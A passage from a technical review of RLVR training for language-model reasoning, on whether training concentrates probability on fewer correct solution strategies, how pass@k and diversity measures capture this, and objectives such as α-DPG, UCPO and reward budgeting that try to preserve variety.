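Longer training produced clearer gains. ProRL, NVIDIA's prolonged training recipe, used a very small KL penalty and reset its reference model. One ProRL model solved 48 problems that its base model never solved within the sampling budget, 39 of them outside mathematics. On a hard graph-colouring task, accuracy with one attempt rose from 12% to 96%. Other problems became harder to solve, even with many attempts. On a leg-counting task, one-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and the ProRL model 30%.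 On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts, the base model reached 93.3% and an earlier ProRL model 83.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

Base models already seem capable of most of what trained models do well. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), blinded readers compared a correct solution from a trained model with a wrong one from its base model and named the step that made the difference. On problems that the base model solved in most attempts, they named 26 such steps, all of which also appeared in the base model's own correct solutions. This is consistent with training that reweights existing methods, but it doesn't show whether those methods keep their old proportions.

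### Why pass@k can mislead

Pass@k can fall even when training does not concentrate probability on a few of the correct answers. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the crossover to a widening gap between problems, as training makes some almost certain to be solved and others less likely to be solved.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 30% of attempts. Its average pass@1 is 30% and its pass@64 is almost 100%. After training, it solves one problem in 99% of attempts and the other in 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises to about 50%, but pass@64 falls to 53%. On each problem, the ratio of correct answer A to correct answer B could be exactly 2:1 both before and after training.

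Conversely, B could disappear from every problem in a benchmark without changing pass@k if the model nearly always solves those problems, because pass@k on a single problem depends only on accuracy.

Concentration on one problem can still lower pass@k on another. Suppose strategies A and B both work on the training problems, but only B works on a particular test problem. A model that tries B a third of the time will almost certainly solve the test problem within 64 attempts. If training has made A so dominant that the model tries B only 0.1% of the time, its chance of solving it in 64 attempts is 6%. A fall in pass@k on new problems could therefore come from lost strategies or from the widening gap described above.

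The number of different correct answers in a set of samples depends on accuracy as well as diversity, so it can rise even as the model shifts towards one correct answer. In the running example, eight samples from the reference model contain 1.40 different correct answers on average. After ordinary gradient training to 90% accuracy, the average rises to 1.72, although the ratio of A to B has moved from 2:1 to 5:1.

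d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid this problem by looking only at correct answers. Their measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, which equals one minus the sum of the squared shares. In the example it falls from 0.44 to 0.28. It still can't detect every change in proportions, because swapping the shares of A and B would leave it at 0.44.

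### Counting solutions with a program

This measure requires a way to decide when two answers count as different. In ModeBench, a benchmark built by d'Aliberti and colleagues, the verifier decides this. In one of its five tasks, the model colours a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and each valid colouring is a separate solution. In another, it writes a short Python function that returns a factor of each of four numbers, and two programs count as the same solution if they return the same factors. The other three tasks involve arithmetic puzzles, algebra and choosing ingredients. Each task has 384 training problems and 128 test problems.

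Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, another objective for verifiable rewards. They used five random seeds, and each run made eight passes over the training problems with 16 rollouts per problem. Diversity among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and objective. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22. The researchers tested a KL penalty in a separate experiment, so these runs probably had none.

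This is strong evidence of concentration, with two limits. The measure covers only problems with at least two correct answers, and which problems qualify can change as accuracy improves, so some of the measured concentration may come from averaging over different problems. The tasks also require a short answer without reasoning, usually in fewer than 200 tokens, so the results may not carry over to long solutions.

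d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and found that their answers were also highly concentrated. Each model's answers were only as diverse as an even split among fewer than 1.5 solutions. On 128 harder graph problems, all 1,024 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. On the Python task, 500 attempts at a problem found, on average, between one and four of the several hundred available solutions. The tests did not compare these models with earlier checkpoints, so they don't show that RLVR caused the concentration.

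### Which solutions disappeared in Countdown?

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, followed a model through training on Countdown, in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B using PPO without a KL penalty and drew 320 samples for each of 150 test problems:

| Checkpoint | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
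|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The base model put fewer than 3% of its outputs in the required format, so it produced hardly any correct answers to count. Zhou and Li therefore measured the loss of solutions from step 50, when the model was using the format reliably. The share of solutions found fell by 67% from that step.

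A little over half of that fall came from problems that the model stopped solving altogether. The model solved 58 problems at both step 50 and step 275, and another 33 only at step 50. On the 58, the share of all solutions it found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. Weighted by 58/150, that drop accounts for about 11 of the 22.6 percentage points lost. The remaining 12 points came from the 33 problems it stopped solving.

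The fall on the 58 problems is good evidence that the model's correct answers became concentrated on fewer solutions. At step 275, the model gave about 236 correct answers per problem in 320 attempts, so it had many chances to produce other solutions. It still reproduced only 31% of the individual solutions it had found at step 50, counting all problems solved at that step.

The model lost some solutions because it stopped choosing their first operation, though it could still complete them when given the opening. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operator, such as "4 ×", and found 28 groups that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied the opening, the later model completed a correct solution from the same group 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% at step 50.

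A model may have a good reason to abandon a strategy. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that 3-billion-parameter models moved away from methods that had often failed before training, and frequently guessed without calculating, so the strategies were not equally good to begin with. In Countdown, the completion rate was 13 percentage points lower for the abandoned openings than for those the model kept, but the uncertainty runs from 38 points lower to 13 points higher. The abandoned openings may have been less reliable, equally reliable or even slightly better.

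### Scoring the same solutions twice

Zhou and Li also came close to comparing individual outputs by calculating how likely the model was, at steps 25 and 275, to produce each of 1,530 correct solutions written by a program. Between those steps, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 nats for tokens before the first operator, but by only 0.28 nats for those after it. In a second model, which others had trained with GRPO, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

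The average correct solution in the test became less likely, even though average accuracy was rising. If the policy had kept the proportions among correct outputs, then on a problem whose accuracy rose from 0.5% to 28.5%, the probability of every correct output would have grown by a factor of 57, or about 4 nats.

However, the model didn't write these solutions. If training changed the phrases that begin its answers, a solution that begins differently would become less likely even if the model still used the same arithmetic. Comparing the changes for different solutions to the same problem would reduce this difficulty, because a change of wording would affect them all similarly. The experiment also starts from step 25, when training had already changed the model, so it doesn't measure change from the reference model.

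### Longer mathematical solutions

No program can list every way to solve an ordinary mathematics problem. Zhou and Li used two substitutes: the entropy of the first calculation in a solution, and the proportion of samples with a distinct sequence of calculations. They averaged both over six benchmarks, with 64 samples per problem:

| 7-billion-parameter model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation | Distinct sequences |
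|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5, after SimpleRL | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 | 44.4% |
| Olmo 3, before RLVR | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 | 78.6% |
| Olmo 3, after RLVR | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 | 76.3% |

SimpleRL greatly reduced the variety of calculations, while pass@64 hardly changed. Some of that reduction may come from fewer mistakes, since the measures of variety don't separate correct samples from wrong ones.

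Removing the KL penalty need not cause a large loss in pass@64 or variety. Olmo 3's developers trained it without a penalty, yet pass@64 rose and variety fell only slightly. SimpleRL kept a penalty and lost more variety, but the two projects also differed in their data, algorithms and starting models, so the comparison doesn't show that penalties are harmful. Olmo 3 had already learned from example solutions and from pairs of better and worse answers, and Zhou and Li suggest that this staged training helped to preserve its variety.

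*SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), by contrast, found that trained models' successful solutions tended to use a narrower range of problem-solving heuristics than the base models' did, most clearly in Olmo 3. It described each successful solution by the heuristics it used, then checked how much of the base model's range the trained model's solutions covered. The two results can both be true, because a model could keep varied first calculations while relying on fewer heuristics. Whether training appears to narrow a model's strategies therefore depends heavily on how a strategy is defined.

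One GSM8K problem gives a more direct comparison. The task is to find how many cookies someone baked last year, either by working backwards from the final number or by setting up an equation. The Qwen base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct solutions, or 17%. After SimpleRL, it never did so in 64 attempts, 53 of which used the same equation. If it had kept the 17% share, it would have worked backwards about 11 times, and the chance of never doing so would be less than one in 100,000. Olmo 3 worked backwards 8 times before RLVR and 6 times after. Zhou and Li chose this problem as an illustration, so it shows that a common correct strategy can vanish but not how often this happens.

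Much of this narrowing may be unnecessary for accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the base model wrote the solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This recovered most of the accuracy gain from training and kept much of the base model's diversity. At large k, the combination solved more problems than either model alone.

Zhou and Li list *Echo Chamber*, a 2025 paper by Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, among studies that reported that outputs narrowed rapidly. They list *Rewarding the Unlikely*, by He, Fried and Welleck, and *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, by Song, Kempe and Munos, among attempts to counter this narrowing. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* describes work by Plyusov and colleagues in which problems with high success rates drove the strongest concentration. This agrees with the running example,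 where most of the shift from 2:1 to 14:1 happens after accuracy passes 90%.

### Can strategy collapse destroy accuracy?

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) make the stronger claim that the loss of strategies eventually causes accuracy to collapse. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, GRPO plus a KL penalty, and GRPO plus a Jensen–Shannon penalty. With all five methods, accuracy on AIME 2026 improved for a while and then fell abruptly.

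They define strategies by how training on one output affects the others. For each output, they calculate the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. If the gradients of two outputs point in similar directions, raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. Two outputs belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other in this way and have nearly the same effects on all the other outputs examined.

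As a check on this definition, DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled the methods in correct solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written for MATH-500 problems. Solutions with the same label reinforced each other much more than solutions with different labels. The gradients therefore capture something close to what a person would call a method, although the check relies on another model's labels.

#### How fast do the strategies vanish?

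The paper's main theorem predicts that one strategy will take nearly all the probability on a problem after far fewer training steps than there are tokens in an output. The experiments limited outputs to between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, so the theorem predicts that this will take at most a few thousand steps. Huang and colleagues considered it impractical to track each strategy's share during training, so they monitored a substitute called the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI).

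MEI measures how similar the rollouts in a group are, using the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the logits. It is the squared length of the summed gradients divided by the sum of their squared lengths. Unrelated gradients give a value of about 1, and 16 identical ones give 16. The index rose before accuracy collapsed, and the paper sets its alarm threshold at 1.013. For 16 gradients of equal length, that corresponds to an average cosine similarity of only 0.0009, so the alarm can go off when rollouts have become very slightly more alike, even if no single strategy has taken over. Wrong answers and similar wording also affect the index, so it can't show how the correct strategies' shares changed.

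The main theorem, that one strategy takes over within this early period, also conflicts with an estimate in the proof of the second theorem. Under that estimate, the log-probability of any output changes over the same period by roughly the learning rate times the output's length. With the paper's settings, that is about 0.001 to 0.01, which would leave the strategies' shares almost unchanged. Huang and colleagues interpret the conflict as the reason accuracy can't last, but it could also mean that one of the approximations is wrong.

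#### Does accuracy need several strategies?

The second theorem sets a minimum number of strategies for a given accuracy, counted across the whole test set. For 500 problems and 80% accuracy, the approximate minimum is 2 × 500⁰·⁸, or about 290. A model with one strategy per problem would have 500, well above the minimum. A model can therefore lose every alternative strategy on every problem without losing accuracy, just as "always A" in the running example is never wrong.

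The paper's examples suggest more ordinary failures. On a question about a geometric sequence, the collapsed model chose a suitable formula but simplified a fraction incorrectly. On a physics question, it found the right answer several times but kept checking its work without stopping. Neither example shows that the model lacked a suitable strategy. The experiments provide stronger evidence for a link between growing similarity and later collapse than for the proposed cause.

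#### The theorem about KL penalties

A third theorem states that no fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty can always prevent concentration. It applies when one strategy has a higher effective reward than the others. For the usual KL penalty, the best strategy gets at least 1 − ε of the probability when

reward gap / β ≥ log( (1 − s₀)(1 − ε) / (s₀ · ε) ),

where s₀ is its share under the reference model. If that share is one third, it gets 99% of the probability once the gap is 5.3 times β.

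This agrees with the earlier result for strategies with different success rates, but it doesn't show that a penalty fails for equally good ones. Huang and colleagues argue that exactly equal rewards are unlikely in practice. Their effective rewards also include how training on one strategy affects another, so two strategies that always give correct answers can still have different effective rewards.

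### What would a direct test look like?

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines collapse as training that concentrates correct answers on a much smaller effective number of strategies, suppressing some that the initial policy used appreciably. The effective number is the exponential of the entropy of the strategies' shares of correct answers. For two strategies, it is 1.89 when the split is 2:1 and 1.28 when it is 14:1. Turning wrong answers into correct ones doesn't count as collapse.

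However, the effective number is also 1.89 if A and B swap places. Testing whether a policy keeps the reference model's proportions requires the change in each strategy's share:

1. Choose problems that the reference model can solve in several ways, and train from it with β = 0. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and add runs with a correctly computed penalty.
2. Draw many samples for the same problems from the reference model and from trained models of equal accuracy.
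3. Keep the correct samples and label their strategies by a fixed rule, without knowing which model wrote them.
4. For each strategy, calculate log(share after training / share before training) and plot it against the share before training.

If training keeps the proportions, every point lies at zero, apart from sampling error. In the running example at 99% accuracy, ordinary gradient steps would put A at +0.34 and B at −1.62. The pattern across strategies and runs would help to identify the cause:

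| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All changes near zero | Training keeps the reference model's proportions |
| Common strategies gain in every run | The average update favours likelier answers |
| Different strategies win in different runs | Chance differences in the rollouts |
| Strategies with high initial success rates gain | Training favours reliable methods |

Separating the last explanation from the others requires wrong samples too, since a strategy's success rate depends on how often it fails.

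The test needs many samples, because estimating a 10% share with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 correct answers. A reference model with 30% accuracy would need 3,000 attempts per problem, and one with 1% accuracy would need 90,000. The reference samples should also be split in two, one half for each axis of the plot. Otherwise, a strategy overcounted by chance would look both more common at the start and more likely to lose share, which could hide a real tendency for common strategies to gain.

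Scoring existing outputs takes less work than sampling and labelling new ones. If a policy keeps the proportions among correct outputs, log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every correct output to a given problem. In the running example at 99% accuracy, it would be 1.19 for both A and B if the proportions were kept, but 1.53 for A and −0.43 for B after ordinary gradient steps. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculated these log-probability differences token by token for DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, using 32 responses to each AIME 2024 problem. Adding them up over each correct response would show whether individual outputs kept their proportions. Changes in wording would also make the totals differ, so measuring the share of each strategy would still require sampling and labelling.

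## Which objectives say how correct answers should share probability?

A right-or-wrong reward does not determine how the model splits probability between correct answers A and B, and ordinary training tends to make the split more uneven. Several methods try to counter this by changing the objective or the advantages. Some aim for a specific split, either the reference model's 2:1 or an even 1:1, while others only weaken the tendency to concentrate probability on fewer answers. Most of the tests use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and report pass@k, which does not measure the resulting split.

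### Aiming for the reference model's shares

Kruszewski and colleagues train directly towards the conditioned reference, so they need a measure of how far the policy is from it. Reverse KL does not work because it averages log(π(y)/target(y)) over the policy's own outputs, and the target gives wrong answers zero probability. A language model gives every output some probability, so the average always includes a division by zero. The divergence is therefore infinite for every such policy, as Dymetman points out, so it cannot be used to distinguish a model that is wrong half the time from one that is wrong once in a million attempts.

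Forward KL averages log(target(y)/π(y)) over the target's outputs, which are all correct, so it stays finite. For the reference model in the running example, it is log(1/0.3), or 1.20. Its weakness is that it penalises mistakes only indirectly, through the probability they take away from correct answers.

The family of α-divergences lies between the two. For α between 0 and 1, the divergence is

D = ( 1 − Σ target(y)^(1−α) · π(y)^α ) / ( α(1 − α) ).

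It approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. Here is how it scores two imperfect policies in the running example, one that always answers A and one that keeps the 2:1 ratio but is wrong 10% of the time:

| α | Always A | 60% A, 30% B, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at 0 (forward KL) | Infinite | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 0.41 | 100 |
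| Limit at 1 (reverse KL) | 0.41 | Infinite |

With a small α, the objective heavily penalises dropping a correct answer, and with a large α it heavily penalises wrong answers. The conditioned reference is the optimum for every α if the model can represent it. If the model can't, the optimum depends on α. The choice of α also changes the path that training takes.

The training method, called α-DPG, replaces the usual reward with

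( target(y)/π(y) )^(1−α) − 1.

Every wrong answer gets −1. A correct answer gets more if the policy produces it less often than the target does. For example, if the policy in training now gives A 75%, B 15% and the wrong answer 10%, an average step of size 1 with α = 0.25 lowers A's logit by 0.03 and raises B's by 0.13, so the ratio of A to B moves back towards 2:1. With α = 0.999, the step raises A's logit by 0.075 and B's by 0.015, almost the same as with raw rewards.

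The target probability of a correct output is π₀(y) divided by the reference model's accuracy, which the program estimates from the rollouts. α-DPG has no KL penalty, but it still needs the frozen reference model to calculate π₀(y), so a team that removed the penalty to save memory would lose that saving. The ratio in the reward can become very large for a rare output. Kruszewski and colleagues cap the reward at 10 and report that training with α of 0.5 or less is unstable without a cap.

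They tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems and kept 200 for testing. GRPO without a penalty raised pass@1 well above the starting model's, but the starting model overtook it at 16 attempts. With α = 0.25, α-DPG had the highest pass@256 of any method, and its pass@1 was still considerably better than before training. With α = 0.999, it generally did better than GRPO at every number of attempts.

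The same experiment partly supports the ordinary KL penalty. GRPO with β = 0.1 improved pass@1 with little effect on pass@256, whereas GRPO with β = 0 lost coverage. The penalised run and the run with α = 0.25 each failed to solve only three problems that the starting model could solve. The run with α = 0.25 performed better than the penalised run throughout.

Kruszewski and colleagues also counted the proof commands and previously proved theorems that each model used. Models that used a greater variety tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. They did not compare each proof's share with its share in the starting model, so the experiment shows that α-DPG keeps more variety but not that it reaches its target.

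The target distribution over correct answers can also change with the policy. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* describes LAD, a method by Li and Li that preserves the previous policy's proportions among correct answers. Such a method would not undo earlier shifts in those proportions, just as a KL penalty would not if its reference policy were reset.

### Making the shares equal

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* proposes a method of the same name, UCPO, that aims for an even split. Write p for accuracy, s for the policy's within-correct distribution and u for the even split. The objective is

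log p − τ · KL(u ‖ s),

where τ sets the strength of the second term. Its maximum is zero, which only a fully correct policy with an even split can reach. With τ = 0.2, a fully correct policy scores −0.01 if its ratio of A to B is 2:1 and −0.14 if the ratio is 14:1. "Always A" scores minus infinity, because u gives half its probability to an answer that the policy never produces.

In training, UCPO redistributes GRPO's advantages among the correct rollouts:

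1. For each of the n correct rollouts, calculate 1/π(y), then rescale these inverses to sum to one.
2. Give each rollout a weight of (1 − τ)/n plus τ times its rescaled inverse.
3. Multiply its GRPO advantage by n times this weight.

In a group of ten with two As, one B and seven wrong answers, the inverses are 5, 5 and 10, which rescale to 25%, 25% and 50%. With τ = 0.2, the advantage of each A falls from 1.53 to 1.45, and B's rises to 1.68. The two As' combined advantage is still 1.7 times B's, compared with twice B's under GRPO.

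If A and B each have their own logit, these advantages slow the drift towards A but do not reverse it. The objective would reverse it once accuracy passes 1 − τ, or 80%. This difference arises because the program reweights the advantages after GRPO has subtracted the group average. To match the objective, it would need to reweight the rewards before that subtraction. Groups that are entirely correct also still produce no update, although the objective would keep moving the probabilities of correct answers towards an even split. In the paper's simulation with 20 possible outputs, UCPO kept the probabilities of the correct ones close to equal. The advantage formula alone would not produce this from an unequal start, so the simulation may have followed the objective more closely.

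The theory treats each correct output as a group of solutions that share a strategy, but the weights use the probability of a single text. For long texts, these probabilities differ so much that the least likely correct rollout gets almost all of the redistributed share. With seven correct rollouts and τ = 0.2, the method multiplies that rollout's advantage by about 2.2 and the others' by 0.8. Longer texts are usually less likely, so the method may reward length as well as unusual reasoning.

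The language-model tests used β = 0, τ = 0.2, eight rollouts per prompt and 10,000 mathematics problems. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@64, in per cent, averaged over five benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | UCPO | Pass@k training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 39.7 / 78.3 | 35.1 / 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 42.7 / 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 33.9 / 73.2 | 28.8 / 71.1 |

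UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. Pass@1 fell by 2 points on the smallest model and hardly changed on the other two. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 13 points on AIME 2024, or four problems out of 30. The average fraction of expressions in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution also rose, from 0.182 to 0.215. This is good evidence of more variety, though it doesn't show how evenly the model divides its probability.

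### Dividing the reward by frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reaches an even split more directly. Its method, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. A common answer appears in more rollouts but receives a smaller reward each time, and the two effects cancel.

With exact updates and a separate logit for each outcome, the logit of outcome i changes at the rate

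r(i) − π(i) · Σ r,

where the sum runs over the rewards of all outcomes. In the running example the sum is 2. At the start, the rates are 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and −1.4 for the wrong answer, so B gains on A. The changes stop when A and B each have 50%.

The GRPO version estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose a group has two rollouts with correct answer A, one with correct answer B and seven with wrong answers. Each A gets a reward of 1/0.2 = 5 and B gets 1/0.1 = 10. After normalisation, the two As have a combined advantage of 1.8 and B has 2.4. The method can still provide a training signal when every rollout is correct, because rarer answers get larger rewards than common ones.

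The method depends on recognising repeated outcomes. If every solution is a different text and each text counts as its own outcome, all correct rollouts in a group receive the same reward and the method becomes ordinary GRPO. The same happens if the outcome is the final answer and the problem has only one right answer. To balance an algebraic and a geometric solution, someone has to supply a rule that tells them apart.

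With graded rewards, the target gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. This can leave a lot of probability on poor outcomes, since 100 outcomes with a reward of 0.01 together get as much probability as one with a reward of 1.

The clearest test used small grids in which several regions had equally high rewards. On a two-dimensional grid, GRPO concentrated on one region, while the scaled version found them all and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. All the methods compared also had an entropy bonus. The paper also reports less concentration in molecule generation and in language-model tests with several valid hypotheses.

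### Flattening the reference model's preferences

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, add a bonus for unlikely correct outputs and a penalty for unlikely wrong ones. In their theory, a correct output earns 1 − γ · log π₀(y), where γ sets the size of the bonus. Substituting this into the formula for the penalised optimum gives correct outputs probabilities proportional to

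π₀(y)^(1 − γ/β).

The split therefore depends on γ/β. The ratio of A's probability to B's is 2:1 when γ is zero, 1:1 when γ equals β, and 1:2 when γ is twice β. When β is small, even a small γ can nearly eliminate A. With γ = 0.03 and β = 0.001, B would be over 500 million times as likely as A.

In practice, Gai and colleagues use the probability under the policy that generated the rollouts. If that policy stays close to the current one, the exponent becomes β/(β + γ). The ratio then moves towards 1:1 as γ grows but never reverses. At β = 0, the optimum is an even split. The bonus still applies to individual texts, so it has the same problem with wording and length as UCPO.

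Gai and colleagues attribute concentration to two biases. The first, "selection bias", arises because a finite sample is more likely to include common correct answers, and only sampled answers are rewarded. This can change the ratio of A to B. The second, "reinforcement bias", is that each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its reference probability. On its own, this keeps the ratio at 2:1, so it is a bias only if the goal is a more even split.

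Tests of differential smoothing covered Countdown and mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. In a comparison with the base model, GRPO was 9.5 points ahead with one attempt but 3.8 points behind with 8,192, while differential smoothing was 12.7 points ahead with one attempt and 1.6 points ahead with 8,192. The differential smoothing objective keeps a KL term, and on Countdown its gain over GRPO averaged about 3.2% across several penalty strengths.

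### Training on pass@k

Some methods use pass@k itself as the training objective and reward k attempts together. For a prompt with accuracy p, the slope of pass@k is

k · (1 − p)^(k−1).

The slope shows how strongly training pushes accuracy up. With k = 8, it is about 7.5 at 1% accuracy and less than one millionth at 90%. Training therefore concentrates on hard prompts and puts almost no weight on those the model usually solves.

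Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derived the optimum with a KL penalty added. It has the usual form, with β replaced by β divided by this slope at the optimal accuracy. All correct answers to a prompt are still multiplied by the same factor, so they keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. In the running example with k = 4 and β = 0.1, the optimum gives 44% to A, 22% to B and 34% to the wrong answer. Its pass@4 is already nearly 99%, so raising accuracy further would increase the reward by less than it would increase the penalty. With the same β, the optimum for ordinary training has 99.99% accuracy.

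At β = 0, the pass@k objective scores A and B equally, and on a single prompt its exact gradient steps follow the same path as those of the ordinary objective. But training slows so much at high accuracy that it may never reach the late stage where most of the concentration happens. This would help explain why pass@k training had higher pass@64 than GRPO in the UCPO tests, while its pass@1 was 4.7 to 6.7 points lower.

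Matrenok and colleagues use their result to avoid sampling k attempts at a time. They estimate the reference model's accuracy on each prompt once, then adjust β or the reward for that prompt. With k = 2 and k = 4, their method matched a dedicated pass@k method on difficult problems from the MATH dataset, using only one new rollout per prompt. On AIME 2026, models of 4 and 7 billion parameters trained with k above 1 usually gained less at pass@1 than those trained with k = 1, but overtook them when allowed more attempts.

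The mathematics experiments kept a KL penalty. A version of GRPO without the penalty gave similar results on programming problems, where the reward was the fraction of tests passed. For right-or-wrong rewards, multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by a constant would have no effect in standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the constant.

### Sharing a fixed reward

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt a total reward of 1, split equally among its correct rollouts. If only one of eight rollouts is correct, it gets the whole reward, and its advantage is 0.88 after subtracting the average reward of the eight. If seven are correct, each gets 1/7 and has an advantage of 0.02.

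With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, the average update increases

pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@7/7.

Reward budgeting also depends only on accuracy, so it doesn't specify how A and B should share probability. In a group with two As and one B, the As together still get twice as much push as the B. The method mainly changes how much each prompt counts. A prompt with 10% accuracy gets nearly five times the weight of one with 90%, but the easier prompt still gets a useful push, unlike with pass@8.

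Jia and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B with and without a KL penalty, using eight responses per problem on five benchmarks:

| Qwen3-8B, average accuracy | With a penalty | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| GRPO with reward budgeting | 66.5% | 65.7% |

Reward budgeting helped in both settings, while removing the penalty made little difference. Entropy usually fell with reward budgeting, so the higher accuracy did not depend on more random outputs. In a separate test, raising entropy for only the first 500 training steps led to final accuracy no better than in an ordinary run.

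### What each method aims for

| Method | Intended split among correct answers | KL penalty in tests | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-DPG | Reference model's shares | None, but the target uses the reference | 7B, Lean proofs |
| UCPO | Equal | None | 1.5B to 7B, mathematics |
| Inverse probability scaling | Equal for equal rewards | Entropy bonus in the grid tests | Grids, hypotheses, molecules |
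| Differential smoothing | Flatter than the reference | KL term in the objective | 1.5B to 8B, mathematics and Countdown |
| Pass@k training, in the version by Matrenok and colleagues | Reference model's shares with a penalty, none without | Both | 4B and 7B, mathematics and code |
| Reward budgeting | None of its own | Both | 3B and 8B, mathematics |

### Which split is worth having?

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* proves that if some correct outputs stop working, an even split retains the most probability in the worst case, where the outputs lost are those that do the most damage. If A fails, a policy with a 1:1 split still succeeds half the time, while one that favours A 2:1 succeeds a third of the time.

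A 2:1 split already provides most of this protection. Suppose only B works on a new problem and the model has eight attempts. The probability that it tries B at least once is 99.6% at 1:1, 96% at 2:1 and 42% at 14:1. Avoiding severe concentration matters much more here than choosing between the reference model's shares and equal ones.

Equal shares also depend on how the solutions are grouped. If the groups are algebra and geometry, each gets 50%. If algebra is split into substitution and elimination, each of the three groups gets a third, and algebra's total rises to 67% although no solution has changed. The conditioned reference avoids this problem because a group's share is always the sum of its members' shares.

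Equal shares are even riskier when the verifier is imperfect. Suppose the reference model writes program A 20% of the time, program B 10% of the time, and program C once in 100,000 attempts, and C passes only because it contains the expected test results. The conditioned reference gives C a share of about 0.003%, while an equal split among the three programs gives it a third.

Keeping the reference model's shares is safer in this respect, but a useful method that the model rarely uses then stays rare. A team that wants to search widely for new proofs may therefore have a good reason to flatten the distribution, provided the verifier is reliable.

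Variety matters less to a user with one attempt, who does best when the model always chooses its most reliable strategy. Even with several attempts, spreading probability can lower the chance that any of them succeeds. Gai and colleagues found that an entropy bonus lowered pass@8 by 9% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 distinct correct solutions, and raised it by 3.4% on Countdown problems with an average of 15.7. They compared only four tasks, but the pattern makes sense, since variety can't help much when a problem has few distinct correct solutions.

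Kruszewski and colleagues also suggest starting with a small α, to keep many solutions, and raising it later to improve accuracy on a single attempt. They have not tested this, but the order is sensible. Training can easily narrow a varied model, but it is harder to recover a solution that has almost disappeared, because it may not appear in the rollouts.
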